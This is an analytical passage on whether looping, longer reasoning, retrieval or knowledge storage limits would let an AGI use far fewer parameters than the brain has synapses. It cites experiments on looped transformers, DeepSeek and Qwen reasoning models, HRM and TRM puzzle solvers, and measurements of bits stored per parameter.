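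Jaggi found an even larger benefit, a reduction in loss of about 0.1, from leaving the first two and last two layers out of the sharing. He attributes this to those layers' special roles in taking in text and making predictions. But adding the unshared layers also nearly doubled the number of stored parameters, from 65 to 121 million, which may explain part of the benefit. Ekbote and colleagues, who kept the parameter count fixed, generally got the best results from looping the entire stack.

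| Shared model | Its parameters | Ordinary model it matched | Saving | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, smaller | 1.4 billion | 4 billion | 2.9 times | Benchmarks, different training data |
| Ouro, larger | 2.6 billion | 8 billion | 3.1 times | Benchmarks, different training data |
| Parcae | 770 million | 1.3 billion | 1.7 times | Same training data |
| Four loops, Schwethelm and colleagues | 410 million | 580 million | 1.4 times | Fitted loss, same training data |
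| Shared experts, Jaggi | 3.50 billion | 7.12 billion | 2.0 times | Loss and benchmarks, short training |

Looping and shared experts both exploit similarities between layers, so a model that already uses one gains less from the other, and their savings do not fully multiply.

### How many loops would a hundredfold saving take?

If a synapse is worth one parameter and looping has to make up the whole difference in size between a trillion-parameter model and the brain, the model's effective parameter count must be at least 100 times its real count. If the model loops all of its layers, N_once is zero and the effective count is r^φ times the real count, so the model needs at least 100^(1/φ) loops.

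| Exponent | Loops for a twofold saving | For a tenfold saving | For a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (shortened backpropagation) | 6 | 430 | 180,000 |
| 0.46 (main experiment) | 5 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 0.65 (hyperconnections) | 3 | 35 | 1,200 |

Only the twofold column is close to what the experiments tested, and the other two extrapolate far beyond the data. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the exponent to models with at most eight loops, and they describe their formula as an approximation that applies before the gains saturate. The small models that Ekbote and colleagues tested were already getting worse by 32 loops. A hundredfold saving could take many more loops than the table suggests, or it may not be achievable with any number of loops.

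Looping every layer is also the most favourable case. If the model used half of its parameters only once per token, as the four-loop model in the main experiment did, it would have to loop the other half more times to compensate, about 100,000 instead of 22,000 at an exponent of 0.46.

Training such a model would be difficult. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why looped models become unstable. Separate layers start out pushing a token's state in nearly unrelated directions, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of layers. A shared block pushes in similar directions every time, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of loops. With 22,000 loops, the combined effect would be about 150 times as large as that of 22,000 separate layers. Dividing each contribution by the number of loops solves the problem in theory, but Wang and colleagues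 tested this only up to eight loops and 384 executed layers.

Prairie and colleagues found that, once a model is trained, the benefit of extra loops levels off at around the average number used during training. A developer therefore could not avoid the difficulty by training with a few loops and adding thousands afterwards.

Looping would save memory, but the extra computation would be a further obstacle. One pass through a trillion parameters takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, so 22,000 passes would take 4.4 × 10^16 for a single token. That is 220 times the roughly 2 × 10^14 that an ordinary model with 100 trillion parameters would need. Byrnes's upper estimate for the human brain is 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, a brain would take about seven minutes to perform as many operations as the looped model uses on one token. Hyperconnections would reduce the computation to about 12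 times that of the ordinary model, if their exponent of 0.65 still applied at 1,200 loops.

### The brain loops too

The calculation so far accounts for repetition only in the looped model. The brain's feedback loops also send signals through the same synapses repeatedly, much as a looped model reuses its block.

In 2016, Liao and Poggio showed that a very deep network whose layers all share the same weights is equivalent to a shallow network that feeds its output back into itself. They proposed that the visual cortex might similarly get the effect of many layers by using a few areas repeatedly. Experiments on monkeys give the idea some support. In 2019, Kar and colleagues tested monkeys and artificial networks without feedback connections on the same images. When only the monkeys could recognise an image reliably, neurons in a late area of their visual cortex took about 30 milliseconds longer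 to represent the object than when the image was easy for both. That is long enough for signals to make additional trips through the circuit.

If loops make a model's parameters count for more, they should do the same for synapses. Suppose the brain gains from repetition with the same exponent as the models in the main experiment. A trillion-parameter model would then need 22,000 times as many loops as the brain uses, rather than 22,000 in total. Nobody has measured this exponent for brain tissue, and the brain could benefit more or less from each repetition, but there is no good reason to assume it doesn't benefit at all.

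An artificial network can run steps in sequence faster than a brain. Feldman and Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons take several milliseconds to respond, which leaves time for only about a hundred sequential steps each second. A language model with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens a second runs 5,000 layers in the same time. It can therefore pass through its weights many more times while a person is still thinking, but the looping experiments give no reason to expect those passes to make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

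## Can longer computation replace parameters?

Many current language models write out hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a short answer. Each token takes another pass through the same weights. Looping also reuses weights, but it keeps the result of each pass inside the network, while written reasoning adds it to the text. On some tasks, written reasoning has replaced far more parameters than looping has.

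### What written reasoning adds, and what it cannot

A model with 100 layers performs 100 sequential steps in one pass, however hard the question is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that this fixed depth is a basic obstacle to reasoning, because some problems need more sequential steps as they get larger. Writing out intermediate tokens gets around this obstacle, because each token becomes input to the next pass, where another 100 layers can build on it. Over 10,000 tokens, the chain can reach a million dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that an idealised transformer can solve any problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, provided the number of tokens it may write also grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

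The text also serves as working memory. A model multiplying two long numbers can write down each partial product and read it back later through attention. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) gives a formal example using an artificial language whose text follows a hidden tree. A model that keeps a written note of its position in the tree can generate the language exactly by reading only that note. But this memory is small. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens hold at most about 21 kilobytes, while a trillion parameters at two bits each hold 250 gigabytes.

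Reasoning also can't supply facts that the model never learned. A model can work out the area of a triangle from geometry it has learned, but not the year a particular village built its church. For that it needs a search tool or parameters that store the answer.

### How much size does written reasoning replace?

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided a good test in January 2025. Its models V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters and started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length. It then trained much smaller models to imitate R1, using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. This technique is called distillation. The table gives DeepSeek's own scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

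| Model | Parameters | Long reasoning | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | No | 39.2% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Yes | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | Yes | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | Yes | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On the competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model beat V3 with about a ninetieth of the parameters. On the science questions, which need more knowledge, it scored ten points lower than V3. Reasoning helped even less with plain recall. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, DeepSeek reported 24.9 percent for V3 and 30.1 percent for R1, although R1's AIME score was twice V3's.

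Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released a few months later, show the same pattern within one family. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 65.6 percent on the 2025 AIME, against 24.7 percent for the 235-billion-parameter version with reasoning off. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of an exam covering dozens of subjects, the larger model still scored higher, with 89.2 percent against 83.7 percent.

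These ratios don't show how much computation can replace parameters in general. The small DeepSeek models learned their methods from a model with 671 billion parameters, so their scores show how small a network can carry out such reasoning once a larger one has found it. The ratios also depend on running the larger model with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the large Qwen3 model scored 81.5 percent on the 2025 AIME. People can also think for hours and take notes, so the model's main advantage over a brain is that it gets through more steps in an hour.

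### Repeating layers helps reasoning more than recall

Comparisons between finished models mix the effect of longer computation with differences in training. Experiments on looped models separate the two better, because researchers can hold the training data constant. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) points out that a looped model can also repeat its computation without putting each step into words.

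In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) first tested transformers on problems that take several steps, such as adding 32 three-digit numbers. A transformer with 12 separate layers got every sum right, and one with a single layer got none. When the single layer ran 12 times, it got 99.6 percent right with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's parameters.

They then trained language models of up to a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. The table compares a model with 24 separate layers, one with four, and one that ran its four layers six times. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The other rows give average scores, where higher is better.

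| Measure | 4 layers | 4 layers, six loops | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10.12 | 8.79 | 7.40 |
| Questions answered from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Variable assignments | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

Looping closed about half of the gap in perplexity and in answers from memory, but three quarters of the gap in mathematics. The task in the last row was to follow short chains such as "b = 2, d = b, d = ?", and the looped model beat the one with six times as many distinct layers. A looped model therefore reasons better than one would expect from its loss.

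But large models can get some of the same benefit. Saunshi and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model with separate weights, adding a penalty that pushed successive blocks of four layers to resemble one another. Its perplexity hardly changed, at 7.38, but its score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 on mathematics and from 47.5 to 57.2 on variable assignments. So part of the gain comes from making the steps alike.

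In controlled experiments for Ouro, Zhu and colleagues found that looping did not help models store more, but it greatly improved their ability to combine facts and answer questions that take several steps. One likely reason is the order of the layers. To name the capital of the country where a scientist was born, a model has to find the country first and then its capital. If the weights that store capitals are in earlier layers than those that store birthplaces, a single pass finds the country too late to look up its capital, while a looped model can look it up on the next pass.

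Biran and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by copying a model's internal state from a later layer back to an earlier one, which corrected many wrong answers. Without a second pass, a model would have to store the capitals twice, once in its early layers and once in its late ones. Running the same layers again can therefore save parameters even on facts, but the model must still store each fact at least once.

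The two kinds of repetition, looping and written reasoning, also seem to work together. Versions of Ouro that use both were competitive on mathematics and science with reasoning models about three times their size.

### Puzzle solvers with a few million parameters

The most extreme claims for small networks are based on results on puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), published in June 2025 by Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, has only 27 million parameters. It has two small transformers, one of which updates its state several times for each update of the other. An outer loop feeds the result back in for up to 16 rounds, and in training the network learns from its errors after every round. The researchers trained it from scratch on each kind of puzzle, using about 1,000 examples and no other text.

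The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) reportedly scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a test that requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, with 25,000 times as many parameters as HRM, scored 15.8 percent. Large language models have since passed 97 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

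In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two transformers with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has at most 7 million parameters. TRM scored 87 percent on very hard Sudokus, compared with HRM's 55 percent, and 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1. A larger version with four layers and fewer repetitions scored only 79.5 percent on the Sudokus, probably because a larger network can more easily memorise the 1,000 training examples. Tracing errors back through only the last steps of the recursion, as HRM does, lowered TRM's Sudoku score to 56.5 percent.

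In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that HRM scored 32 percent on hidden tasks, slightly below o3-mini-high. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM when trained the same way, so HRM's two-speed design mattered little.

The outer loop mattered much more. A second round added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score. But most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one, and further rounds at test time added less. In this case, longer computation mostly improved the weights learned in training.

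HRM also doesn't see a puzzle's worked examples when it answers. It receives only the new grid and an ID number, and it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that ID, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose ID is new to it. HRM's training data includes the worked examples, but not the answers, for the 400 evaluation puzzles. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. Most of the performance therefore came from learning the rules of those 400 puzzles. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that a substantial part of TRM's score came from solving many altered versions of each puzzle and taking a majority vote.

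The IDs also complicate the parameter count, because the 27 million covers only the two transformers. Each ID has its own list of 512 trained numbers, and each rotated or recoloured variant of a puzzle has its own ID. With 960 puzzles and up to 1,000 variants of each, the table of these lists could contain up to about 490 million numbers.

A network that handles one kind of puzzle can be very small because it has little to learn. A conventional program that solves any Sudoku takes up a few kilobytes. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes the original HRM as a task-specific engine that could not generate text, whereas DeepSeek-R1 can discuss chemistry and write software. The 25,000-fold difference in their sizes therefore mostly reflects R1's wider range of abilities, and we can't use it to estimate how small a general system could be.

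### The same design applied to language

Sapient adapted HRM to language in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), training the model directly on questions and answers. The model has a billion parameters, 37 times as many as the puzzle solver, and uses them four times per token. It scored 60.7 percent on MMLU, the broad exam from which MMLU-Redux derives. No other model in the comparison scored above 56.7 percent, including ordinary transformers with 3 billion parameters that used about the same amount of training computation. That is at least a threefold reduction in parameters, similar to Ouro's.

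The recurrent design accounted for less than half of the improvement over standard training. Scoring an ordinary billion-parameter transformer only on its answers during training, and letting it read each question in both directions, raised its MMLU score from 40.6 to 53.2 percent. Switching to the recurrent design added another 7.6 points. Wang and colleagues write that broad factual knowledge still depends more on size and data, and suggest combining a compact reasoning network with an external store of facts.

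*Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to a Danish and English model with 1.78 billion parameters. The model averaged 77.8 on seven English tests, just above the 77.1 of a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. It scored higher than the larger model on questions about a supplied passage (88.8 to 82.1), but lower on MMLU (67.4 to 79.5) and on a set of hard mathematics problems (48.4 to 74.2). Its training data also consisted largely of worked tasks, which may favour it on tests of this kind. A fivefold saving in parameters is therefore too generous as a general figure. The paper also lists limited factual knowledge among the model's weaknesses.

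### Time, energy and diminishing returns

A model generates reasoning tokens one at a time, so 10,000 of them take more than three minutes at 50 per second. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token would perform 2 × 10^16 operations to generate them, as many as a model with 100 trillion parameters needs to write 100 tokens. If the larger model could answer within 100 tokens, the smaller one would save memory but no computation, which is the trade-off Cannell expects of compact networks. Looping also saves memory but no computation, and Mimir runs about as fast as an unlooped model with as many layers as Mimir executes.

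A model that generates 10,000 tokens to solve a problem could use less energy than the brain of a person who takes an hour to solve it. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that a typical ChatGPT reply of about 500 tokens used 0.3 watt-hours. At that rate, 10,000 tokens would use 6 watt-hours, while a 20-watt brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour.

A more serious limit is that each further increase in computation improves results less. In Saunshi and colleagues' models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of layers executed, so each doubling of the loops added about the same number of points. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 172 times as much computation raised that only to 87.5 percent. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.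 Its AIME score rose from 50 to 57 percent and then levelled off, and forcing it to continue too often could make it repeat itself.

Some models cannot use extra computation unless they were trained with it. When Schneider-Kamp and colleagues ran Mimir's faster module more often than in training, its accuracy mostly stayed level or fell. Running the slower module three times instead of two cut Mimir's score on grade-school mathematics from 86.7 to 0.5 percent.

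They also tested Google's Gemma 4 E2B with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised its English average by ten points but lowered its average for mathematics and code by five. That drop is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek results. The model may already write out its steps on mathematics and code problems when the mode is off, or some of the longer answers may have hit a length limit.

Whether longer computation can replace parameters also depends on how hard the problem is. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a small model with extra computation at test time could beat a model 14 times larger, at equal total computation, on problems the small model sometimes solved unaided. On the hardest problems, the extra computation helped very little and was better used to train a larger model.

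## How many parameters does knowledge take?

Longer reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never learned, so unless an AGI can look things up, the knowledge it needs sets a minimum for its size. Hinton's comparison of GPT-4 with a person suggests that artificial networks store knowledge much more efficiently, since GPT-4 held far more of it in about a hundredth of the connections. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) gives Hinton's figure for the technology behind ChatGPT as 500 billion to a trillion connections. In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton said that a chatbot's performance suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". At another event, according to MIT Sloan, he said that such models hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person.

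### What the comparison leaves out

If GPT-4 knew a hundred times as many facts as a person, with a hundredth of the connections, each of its connections would hold 10,000 times as much factual knowledge. (The factor would be about half that if GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, an often-repeated estimate that OpenAI has never confirmed.) But this would be evidence about the learning algorithm only if the model and the person had been exposed to the same facts.

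A person who read for two hours a day for 50 years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 550 million words. An 8-billion-parameter model cited in *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times as much text. Kim Peek memorised thousands of books, which suggests that a human brain has room for far more text than most people try to remember.

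Hinton also pointed out that copies of a model can share what they learn almost instantly. This gives the model more experience to learn from, which helps explain how it can take in so much, but it doesn't increase how much the model can store per connection.

Counting facts also misses most of what a person knows, such as how to tie a shoelace, what a sister's voice sounds like or where the light switches are at home. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes allows that as little as a tenth of the cortex may hold the kind of information that a language model also has. Comparing only that tenth with GPT-4 would make Hinton's ratio ten times smaller.

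An algorithm can be better because it stores more in each connection or because it needs fewer exposures to each fact. People often remember a fact after hearing it once or twice. Experiments on the storage capacity of language models show that they need many more exposures.

### Counting the bits in a model

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge an ordinary book contains, so it is hard to measure how much of that knowledge a model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating fictional people at random. Each had a name, a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a main subject and an employer. There were 200 possible birth cities, so recording one takes log2 200, or 7.6 bits. Recording all of a person's details except the name takes 47.6 bits. A program turned the details into short English biographies, and the researchers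 trained transformers on them from scratch.

They then measured the probability a model gave each correct detail. A model that has learned nothing about a person gives the right city a probability of 1/200. If training raises that to 1/2, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has learned 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. They added up the bits learned about everyone and divided by the number of parameters to get the bits per parameter.

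When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. No model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter, and a model with one parameter for every 1.8 bits of information in the training facts learned almost all of it. Ten million biographies contain about 516 million bits, including the names, so a model would need roughly 290 million parameters to learn almost all of that information. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

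After 1,000 exposures, the design of the network made little difference, and even models with no feed-forward layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not lower this figure, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less per parameter than a dense one, although it used only 8.8 percent of its parameters on each token. The total number of parameters is therefore a much better guide to how much knowledge a model can store than the number it uses on each token.

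A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on only one wording of each biography could recite it but answer almost no questions about it. Models trained on varied wordings could answer such questions after a little extra training.

### Why the estimates differ

Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits and no pattern connected them. As the data set grew, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. These models had only 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The same study includes a model with 1.5 billion, but only to test whether an outsider can tell which texts were in its training data. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16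 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay et al., October 2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise a set of random facts without error. Each fact linked two entities by one of three relations, as in "Paris, capital of, France". The main result looks very promising for small models, because the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A single layer 19 units wide, with 4,617 parameters, was enough for the largest set, which had 49,920 facts.

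But those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of the 4,617 parameters, which is far more than even a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must have been in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every entity. The count of 4,617 leaves out the table's parameters, of which there were about 316,000. Including them gives 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the 2.04 to 2.19 that Basareh and colleagues report for their six largest data sets.

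In another experiment, they shrank the table by reducing the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, and used more relations to keep the number of facts at 9,216. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all the parameters, the network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and 1.8 with the small one, so the information had mostly moved from one part of the network to another.

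Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N facts with about √N parameters. A trillion yes-or-no facts would then need about a million parameters. But those facts take a trillion bits to record, so each parameter would need around a million binary digits.

| Study | What the models memorised | Largest model | Exposures per item | Bits per parameter |
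|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 500 million | 100 | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 500 million | 1,000 | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | 20 million | Hundreds or more | 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, with perfect recall | About 320,000 | Up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |

Differences in method probably explain why the figure for random sequences is the highest. The models trained on random sequences had no English sentences to learn, and most of them saw each sequence far more than 1,000 times unless the data set was very large. Their figure also counts partial memorisation of data sets that were too big for them, whereas Basareh and colleagues counted only data sets that a model recalled perfectly.

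*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which infers the sizes of unpublished models from the facts they can recall, gives a plausible range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The estimates for a synapse run from about one bit in the mouse cortex to 4.7 in the rat hippocampus, so a parameter doesn't seem to have much more capacity than a synapse. This weakens Hinton's argument considerably. Models may store more facts per connection mainly because their training fills more of the available capacity.

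#### Looping helps with using facts, not storing them

In a version of the biography experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that looping doesn't help models store more. Models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times.

Looping helped a lot when a model had to take many reasoning steps using only a few facts. In one task, models evaluated expressions with up to 24 operations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 23 as hours do at 12, and had to answer without writing down any steps. On the longest expressions, a model with three layers got 11 percent right, and running those three layers four times raised the score to 92 percent. A model with 12 separate layers, which needs as much computation as the looped model, got 35 percent. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain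 three facts together. Reusing weights could therefore save many of the parameters an AGI uses for reasoning, but very few of those that store separate facts.

### How many parameters would a person's knowledge fill?

Byrnes estimates that an adult's brain holds 10 to 100 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, storing that would take 40 to 400 billion parameters, and a trillion parameters could hold 250 gigabytes. The table also shows results for 1 and 3.6 bits per parameter and for other estimates of what the brain holds.

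| What the model has to store | 1 bit per parameter | 2 bits | 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes (Landauer) | 1 billion | 500 million | 280 million |
| 10 gigabytes (Byrnes, 2023) | 80 billion | 40 billion | 22 billion |
| 100 gigabytes (Byrnes, 2024) | 800 billion | 400 billion | 220 billion |
| 59 terabytes (every synapse full, at 4.7 bits) | 470 trillion | 235 trillion | 130 trillion |

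The choice of row matters much more than the choice of column. If Byrnes is right, a model smaller than today's largest open ones could hold everything a person has learned. If people use most of the capacity of their synapses, an AGI with the same knowledge would need more than a hundred trillion parameters. The evidence favours the smaller figures, but they depend heavily on Byrnes's guess about how much more GPT-3 knew than a person.

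Models also store less knowledge per parameter when trained on real data than on invented biographies. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, only one token in eight came from useful biographies and the rest was junk. With 100 exposures per fact, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, or about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing 10 to 100 gigabytes would take 1.6 to 16 trillion parameters, and the upper figure is no longer clearly "far fewer" than the brain's synapses. Most of this loss is avoidable. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, similar to naming its source website, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Repeating the useful facts 1,000 times reduced it to a factor of 1.3 even without a marker.

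A harder problem is that these experiments all measure facts, while much of what a person has learned is skill. The number of bits needed to describe a skill may be a poor guide to the number of parameters needed to carry it out. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a network that plays well needs far more parameters than it would take to store the rules. An AGI with enough parameters to store a person's knowledge might still have too few to use it well.

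One person's knowledge might not be enough either, since an AGI would have to do the work of lawyers, surgeons and plumbers. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. This estimate is less than one bit per word and may be too low, but ten times as much knowledge would still need only 70 billion parameters.

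Covering every obscure fact could take many more parameters. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a vast public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues think longer training would reduce the number of parameters needed. Also, no person knows more than a tiny part of Wikidata.

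### Keeping facts outside the network

A model doesn't have to store a fact that it can look up. In retrieval, a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model reads the answer from them. In 2022 Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind gave a 7.5-billion-parameter model called RETRO access to a database of 2 trillion tokens. RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

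Small models that can search the web now answer simple factual questions almost as accurately as large ones. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38 percent of the questions on the SimpleQA benchmark correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 9 percent. In March 2025, OpenAI reported 90 and 88 percent for versions of the two models with web search. A few months later, Menlo Research reported 83 percent for Jan-nano, a model with 4 billion parameters and a search tool. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, had scored 30 percent without search.

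SimpleQA is easy for a model with search, because one good query often finds the answer. The questions in OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in April 2025, take many connected searches to answer. GPT-4o with browsing answered only 1.9 percent of them correctly, while OpenAI's Deep Research, which had been trained to plan long searches, answered about half. A small model doesn't need to store facts that are on the web, but it still needs to be able to find and combine them.

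Developers can also put facts in a lookup memory, a large table of trained numbers from which the model reads only a few entries at a time. In 2025, Pouransari and colleagues at Apple gave a model with 160 million parameters a memory of 4.6 billion more, from which it fetched 18 million at a time, depending on the topic. The model performed about as well as an ordinary one with more than twice as many parameters, not counting the memory.

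Engram, which researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University described in January 2026, works with short phrases:

1. It takes the last two or three tokens of the text and converts them into positions in a table.
2. It fetches the lists of numbers stored there, which takes the same number of steps however large the table is.
3. It compares them with the model's current state to decide how much weight to give them, and adds the result to that state.

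The researchers compared a 27-billion-parameter model that used Engram with a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size and computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that with the table, the early layers don't need to piece together familiar names and phrases, which leaves more of the network free for reasoning.

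Whether these methods make an AGI smaller depends partly on what one counts. A lookup memory consists of parameters set by training, so it belongs in the total even if it is kept in cheap storage. A database of ordinary text contains no trained parameters, and leaving it out is reasonable in a comparison with the brain, since people use libraries and search engines too.

People may consult their memories in a similar way. Byrnes imagines a man who fails to connect a painting with a silly drawing of himself until a friend mentions the drawing. If his brain checked every memory against every new sight, he would have noticed the connection at once. Byrnes concludes that most memories stay inactive until something in the current thought points to them. A model that searches for what it needs might therefore be at less of a disadvantage to a person than one would expect, provided it knows what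 to search for.

### Can a model reason without the facts?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed separating knowledge from ability as far as possible. In June 2025 he described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for greater ability. It might not have memorised the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and could look up the date. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, he guessed that a core of about a billion parameters might eventually be enough. He said current models are so large because they use much of their capacity to memorise low-quality training text from the internet.

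Some experiments support the idea that facts and reasoning are partly separate. In 2023, Jin and colleagues removed weights from language models and found that recall of facts declined noticeably once more than 30 percent were gone, but the models could still use information supplied in the prompt after losing 60 to 70 percent. Switching off Engram's table in a trained model reduced scores on factual questions to between 29 and 44 percent of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 percent of theirs.

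Merullo and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire tried a more selective method in 2025. They edited a 7-billion-parameter model to suppress the parts of its weights most closely associated with memorised text. The model lost nearly all its ability to recite passages from its training data, but its scores on logical reasoning hardly changed. Its arithmetic performance fell to about two thirds of its original level, perhaps because the model had memorised many sums instead of working them out.

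In all three cases, the model learned to reason while it still had the facts, so removing them afterwards doesn't show that it could have learned to reason without them. Karpathy's core could still be possible even if learning to reason requires those facts, since a developer could train a large model first and then distil its abilities into a small one.

Some knowledge also has to be stored in the network because nobody would think to look it up. A doctor who has never heard of a disease may not search for it, and an engineer has to notice that a problem resembles an old one before looking up the old solution. Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in 1973 that a chess master recognises 10,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and a player who had to search for each pattern would miss most of them. If a pattern takes about 300 bits, as Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for the meaning of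 a word, 100,000 patterns would fill 15 million parameters at 2 bits each. Expertise in a hundred fields with that many patterns each would take 1.5 billion parameters, which is more than Karpathy's billion-parameter core but only 0.15% of a trillion-parameter model.

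## Does learning from little data require spare parameters?

The brain seems to have far more synapses than it needs to store what a person knows. The surplus may let people learn from so little data. By the age of 25, a person has lived for about 800 million seconds. With 10^14 synapses, they have more than 100,000 for each second of life.

Language models are at the opposite extreme. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected the published parameter counts and training data sizes of 257 models. Among dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter. On this view, the brain uses many connections so that it can learn from less experience, and an AGI that learned from as little data as a person would also need many parameters.

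Cannell gives an economic reason for the difference in his comments on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*. A brain can maintain extra synapses easily, but an animal has only a few years in which to learn. Developers are in the opposite position, because text has been plentiful and every extra parameter makes a model more expensive to run. Language models are therefore small partly to save money, so their size doesn't show how large a model would have to be if text were scarce.

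Children hear far fewer words than language models are trained on. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of the AI industry, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear 105 million words by the age of four. It estimates that the real number is 10 to 100 times smaller. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets more than 100,000 times as much text as even the higher figure, though it also learns far more facts than any four-year-old.

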